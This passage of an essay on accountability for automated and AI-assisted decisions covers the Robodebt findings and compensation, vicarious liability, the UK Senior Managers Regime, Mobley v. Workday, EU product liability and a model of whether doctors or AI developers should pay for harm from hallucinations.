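*Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 per person. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), Felicity de Somerville, a mother from Melbourne, told reporters that the benefits service took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* links the scheme to several suicides.

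Critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. In 2020 it agreed to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines can't excuse anyone here, because the system did what its designers had designed it to do. They could have found the error by working through one student's payslips. Responsibility was hard to assign because so many people and bodies were involved. Two departments prepared the scheme, Cabinet approved it, several ministers and department heads oversaw it, and the Ombudsman examined it.

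### What happened to the people behind it

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, referred individuals to other bodies in a section of the report that stayed sealed until 2026.

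Six of those referrals went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). One concerned Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began and later prime minister. Canberra Daily reports that the royal commission referred him for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. The other five concerned senior public servants.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first refused to investigate. Its inspector then found that the NACC's commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by failing to remove himself fully from that decision, as reported in The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*. A new investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner. On 11 March 2026, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six and no corrupt conduct by the other four.

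The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 current and former public servants. In September 2024 it announced that 12 of them had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

| Person | Position at the time | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Minister for social services | No corrupt conduct | None |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of the Department of Human Services | 12 breaches of the code, no corrupt conduct | Resigned in 2023, so no sanction was possible |
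| Renée Leon | Campbell's successor | 13 breaches of the code | Had left, so no sanction was possible |
| Mark Withnell | General manager in the same department | Intentionally misled officials preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015 | No referral for prosecution |
| Serena Wilson | Senior official at the Department of Social Services | Intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No referral for prosecution |
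| Four serving public servants, unnamed | Not published | Breaches of the code | Recommended reprimands, fines and demotions, though one retired first |

Morrison said in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the investigation had also cleared him of misleading Cabinet. According to Information Age's *Failure of government*, Campbell called herself a "scapegoat", and the minister then responsible for government services disputed this.

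Campbell's complaint raises the question of whether a senior person can also be a moral crumple zone. She was not the only one at fault, but the findings against her concern things within her power. The Public Service Commission found that she failed to make sure anyone sought legal advice about the scheme in 2017, and that she let averaging resume that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. It did not uphold allegations that she had misled Cabinet or ordered staff to stop preparing legal advice. Unlike Joan, who had no way to discover her error, Campbell could have commissioned a legal opinion.

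Leaving the public service protected people from most of the penalties. Campbell and Leon need only disclose the findings, if asked, when they seek work with the service in the next five years. The NACC concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Public inquiries often have this problem, because the powers and promises they use to get people to explain themselves can make it harder to punish those people for what they say.

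The NACC's two adverse findings are also about deceiving other officials. Neither is a finding that it was corrupt to demand money from people who didn't owe it. Someone who designs a harmful system openly and with everybody's approval might avoid a finding of that kind.

The Australian Public Service Commission noted that front-line staff and junior officers had properly raised concerns and that senior people had not listened. Blaming those staff would have been unjust, and the inquiries mostly avoided it. The people who received the letters had instead borne the burden of proving they had done nothing wrong.

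The government has paid more than any individual. An earlier settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, which works out to around A$3,800 each on average. The lawyers running the settlement expect to make standard payments between October 2026 and March 2027. They expect to start paying people who requested an individual assessment in mid-2028, so someone wrongly pursued in 2016 could wait 12 years.

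Compensation from a public organisation helps the people it harmed, and the organisation is usually the only source with enough money to pay them. But the money comes from taxpayers, including the people who are owed it, and the prospect of the organisation paying gives an official little reason to be careful if she expects to have left her job before the payment is due.

### Making the employer pay

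In many countries an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers in common-law countries call this vicarious liability. The usual reasons are that the employer benefits from the work, decides how staff do it, and can afford to pay or buy insurance.

If this rule applied to the benefits office, the agency would owe Ruth's claimant the money because she carelessly left the file closed, and he wouldn't have to prove that the agency itself was at fault. The rule would not help Maya's claimant, because an employer is normally liable in this way only if the employee did something wrong, and Maya didn't. Joan's claimant would have a similar problem. Both men would have to show that the agency itself was at fault, for merging the records or designing the screen.

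This gives an agency an incentive to tell its officers so little that nobody could call them careless, since that could reduce its vicarious liability. A court can prevent this by treating the design of the officers' screen as the agency's own negligence, but the claimant then needs evidence about how the agency designed it.

A simpler rule would make the agency pay for every wrongful cut, whoever was at fault. In the earlier example, an unchecked mark cost claimants an average of €240. Even if only one in ten wronged claimants complained and won, each unchecked mark would cost the agency €24. Ruth's effort in checking was worth €5. The agency would also have to pay for her time, but it would have a good reason to reconsider the quota. The best argument for making the agency pay is that Ruth can't change the quota herself.

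The argument is weaker for public bodies than for companies. A firm that loses money may cut its managers' bonuses or go out of business, while an agency can ask for a larger budget. Robodebt, which was supposed to save the government money, cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, but years passed between the decisions and the payments.

### Naming a senior manager in advance

After the 2008 banking crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold senior bankers to account because decisions had passed through committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, was meant to fix this. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas for which she is responsible. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban her, but it must show that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could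 reasonably be expected to take.

The statement is written before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to search committee minutes to find out whose job it was. The regulator must still prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament originally planned to make senior managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the regime began.

The case of Carlos Abarca shows how the approach might apply to bought-in AI. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a supplier, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, was supposed to find out whether the system was ready. In 2023 a regulator fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed the supplier properly.

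If the regime applied to the benefits agency, someone's statement would have to include the marking system. If the regulator asked what she had done about it, a good answer might be that she had tested officers with planted errors, compared the results under different quotas and restored Joan's access to the files. It would be a poor answer to say that nobody had told her about the problem. The head of the Australian Public Service Commission said the same of Robodebt: "Simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it." He added that a department head does not have to know and manage everything, but should make sure staff have the time, resources and information to do their jobs.

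In 2022, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, asked whether firms should give one senior manager specific responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought the existing rules were enough. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on who should answer for harm caused by AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems their firms use.

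It is hard to define "reasonable steps" for a system that its own makers can't fully explain. Cautious managers will refuse useful tools if the standard is too demanding, and a standard that requires only documents will mostly produce paperwork. A named manager can also take the blame for other people's decisions if her statement makes her responsible for a system that the chief executive bought over her objections. She needs the power to switch the system off before anyone can fairly blame her for it, just as an officer needs the conditions for meaningful control.

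### Suing the supplier

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but not the employers.

Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main claims in *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday's software the traditional job of rejecting candidates, which could make the company their agent under US discrimination law. Supplying a spreadsheet that sorts applicants according to an employer's instructions would not make a company an agent. She rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday was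 an employment agency and dismissed his claim that it discriminated intentionally.

In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. According to Workday, employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

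The agency argument suits cases like the hiring process in which an AI system rejects people before the manager sees their names. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and an applicant can't tell whether 100 separate refusals have a common cause. Only the supplier could see the pattern. Employers remain liable for discrimination in their own hiring even if Workday is treated as an agent.

If a manager reads every application and happens to agree with a software score, it is harder to argue that she delegated the decision, and so harder to hold the software's supplier responsible for it. A supplier might then encourage customers to add a quick human approval to each rejection, which would weaken the claim against the supplier without changing who got an interview.

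The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, though they still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can presume some of this if the technology makes it excessively hard to prove. The manufacturer owes an injured patient the same compensation even if a doctor was also at fault.

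The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A patient whose hospital uses faulty software to read scans could therefore benefit from it, but Joan's claimant and a rejected job applicant could not.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof for a wider range of harms in claims against those who supply or use AI, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) attribute some of the remaining ambiguity in EU law to this withdrawal in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. People who lose income or a job through an AI-assisted decision still mostly depend on national law, which varies by country.

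### When the expert should pay and when the developer should

De Chiara and colleagues built a mathematical model to study whether the expert who relies on generative AI or its developer should pay for the harm it causes. The expert might be a doctor choosing between a safe, established drug and an operation that will harm an unsuitable patient. The AI recommends one of them. Sometimes it hallucinates, which here means that its answer rests on false information and is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can check for this, but checking takes effort and doesn't catch every hallucination.

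The paper illustrates the model with an example in which the operation is worth 4 to the doctor. Thirty percent of patients are unsuitable, and operating on one of them does 20 in harm to the patient and 4 in damage to the doctor's reputation and peace of mind. A check lowers her payoff by 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations.

Suppose an AI that hallucinates half the time recommends the operation. The chance that the patient is unsuitable then falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. If the doctor must pay for the harm, operating without a check is worth 4 minus 12.5 percent of 24, which is 1. If the developer must pay whenever the doctor follows the AI's advice, she loses only her reputation when things go wrong, so operating without a check is worth 3.5.

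| Who pays for the harm | Value to the doctor without a check | Value to the doctor with a check | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.0 | 1.9 | Checks |
| The developer | 3.5 | 2.4 | Operates without checking |

When the developer pays, checking is less attractive to the doctor because it sometimes leads her to cancel an operation. She then loses the 4, while most of the harm she prevents would have fallen on someone else. The total value to everyone, including the patient, is 1 without checking and 1.9 with it, so making the doctor pay leads to the better decision.

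A serious drawback of making doctors pay for all the harm is that the developer then invests nothing in accuracy. In the model, buyers can't see how much it has invested, so they won't pay more for a more accurate product. If the developer pays for the harm, it has a reason to improve. With these numbers, each extra percentage point of reliability saves it 0.03 per use if doctors don't check and 0.006 if they do. Careful doctors catch most of the errors the developer would have paid for, so better checking can lead to a worse product.

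De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert pay can be the better rule only if it makes her check the AI's advice. With the paper's numbers, a doctor who must pay will check when the AI is reliable between about 14 and 89 percent of the time. Below that range she ignores its advice, and above it she follows the advice without checking. Once the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check it, the developer should pay, so that it has a reason to keep improving the AI. The paper concludes that the best rule may change as AI improves, and that the switch should come somewhat before doctors would stop checking of their own accord.

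Another possible compromise is for the developer to pay only if the expert has checked. This encourages checking, sometimes too much, because a doctor may check just to shift the damages to the developer. A court would have to establish that she really checked, and in some cases what she found. A decision log might supply that evidence, at some cost. The parties could also split the damages. Increasing the expert's share improves her decisions but makes the developer's product worse.

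Two results are less expected. A doctor who cares a lot about her reputation may use AI less when the developer is liable for errors, because she knows she won't bother to check its output and fears the embarrassment of missing a mistake. If buyers could observe the AI's accuracy, making the expert liable would give both sides the right incentives, since the developer could charge more for a better system. The second result is a good argument for publishing independently measured error rates, whatever the liability rule.

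The model leaves out the employer. Its doctor decides whether to buy the AI and how carefully to use it, but a benefits officer uses whatever her agency gives her. The model also assumes that people calculate accurately and can afford any damages they owe. An officer who owed €6,000 for each mistake probably couldn't afford to pay.

Even so, the model helps with Joan's case. If a check caught fewer than about 11 percent of hallucinations, the doctor in the example would never do one, even if she had to pay for all the harm. Joan catches none, because she can't see the evidence. Making her pay would remove the developer's reason to improve the system without leading her to check anything. In the model, the share of errors a check catches is fixed, but in a benefits office it depends on the screen the manager designs and the quota he sets. If the agency has to pay, he has a reason to improve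 both.

### Whether blaming users protects developers

Some critics think that focusing on users' responsibility mainly benefits technology companies. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, compare this focus to shaming people for using plastic bottles, which distracts from policies that would do more about climate change. Their example is the small notice under ChatGPT's answers saying that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The company builds a product that sounds confident even when it is wrong, then uses one sentence to pass the work of checking to millions of people.

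Their strongest point is that developers can influence how users behave. If a product is designed to seem trustworthy, it is unreasonable to expect users to resist that through willpower alone, and automation bias affects experts too. They also argue that public debate has limited room, so stories about careless individuals crowd out discussion of regulation. They base this on studies of how people talk about climate change, and it is unclear whether it holds for AI. Although the lawyers who cited invented cases got plenty of publicity, California still passed AB 316, which stops companies that develop or use AI from blaming the AI.

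In *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, Yoo and Giannetti argue that users still have duties after a developer has aligned a system well, including monitoring its output and acting when they find biased decisions. They model a user who pays the developer to put more effort into making the system ethical. If the user can't observe that effort and the developer doesn't mind risk, the best contract lets the developer keep whatever benefits the system produces, minus a fixed sum.

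The model doesn't really support the paper's conclusion about users' duties, because the user in it only offers a contract and nobody checks anything. It fits a purchasing department better than Ruth, because an agency could refuse to buy a marking system without a guaranteed error rate, or tie the supplier's fee to the number of correct marks, and an officer can do neither.

The two papers are mostly about different users. Someone who asks a chatbot about his own health is a consumer, and he bears the harm if it misleads him. Ruth, however, has power over the income of a claimant who didn't choose the system, and her duty to read his file existed before the agency bought it. Maitra and colleagues accept this for lawyers, saying they have rightly faced penalties for citing false information. The same reasoning applies to officials, doctors and judges.

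Blaming Ruth also doesn't reduce any blame the developer deserves. If the developer knew that its system misread one hospital's reports and sold it without a warning, that was wrong whether or not she opened the file. Compensation is different because there is only one lost payment to replace, so the more Ruth's agency pays, the less the developer has to. The critics' suspicion is therefore most justified when a company uses a user's carelessness to reduce what it owes, as when a diagnostic software company argues that the doctor should have caught its error. Courts can let the claimant recover the full amount from either the agency or the developer, and leave those two to argue about their shares after he has been paid.
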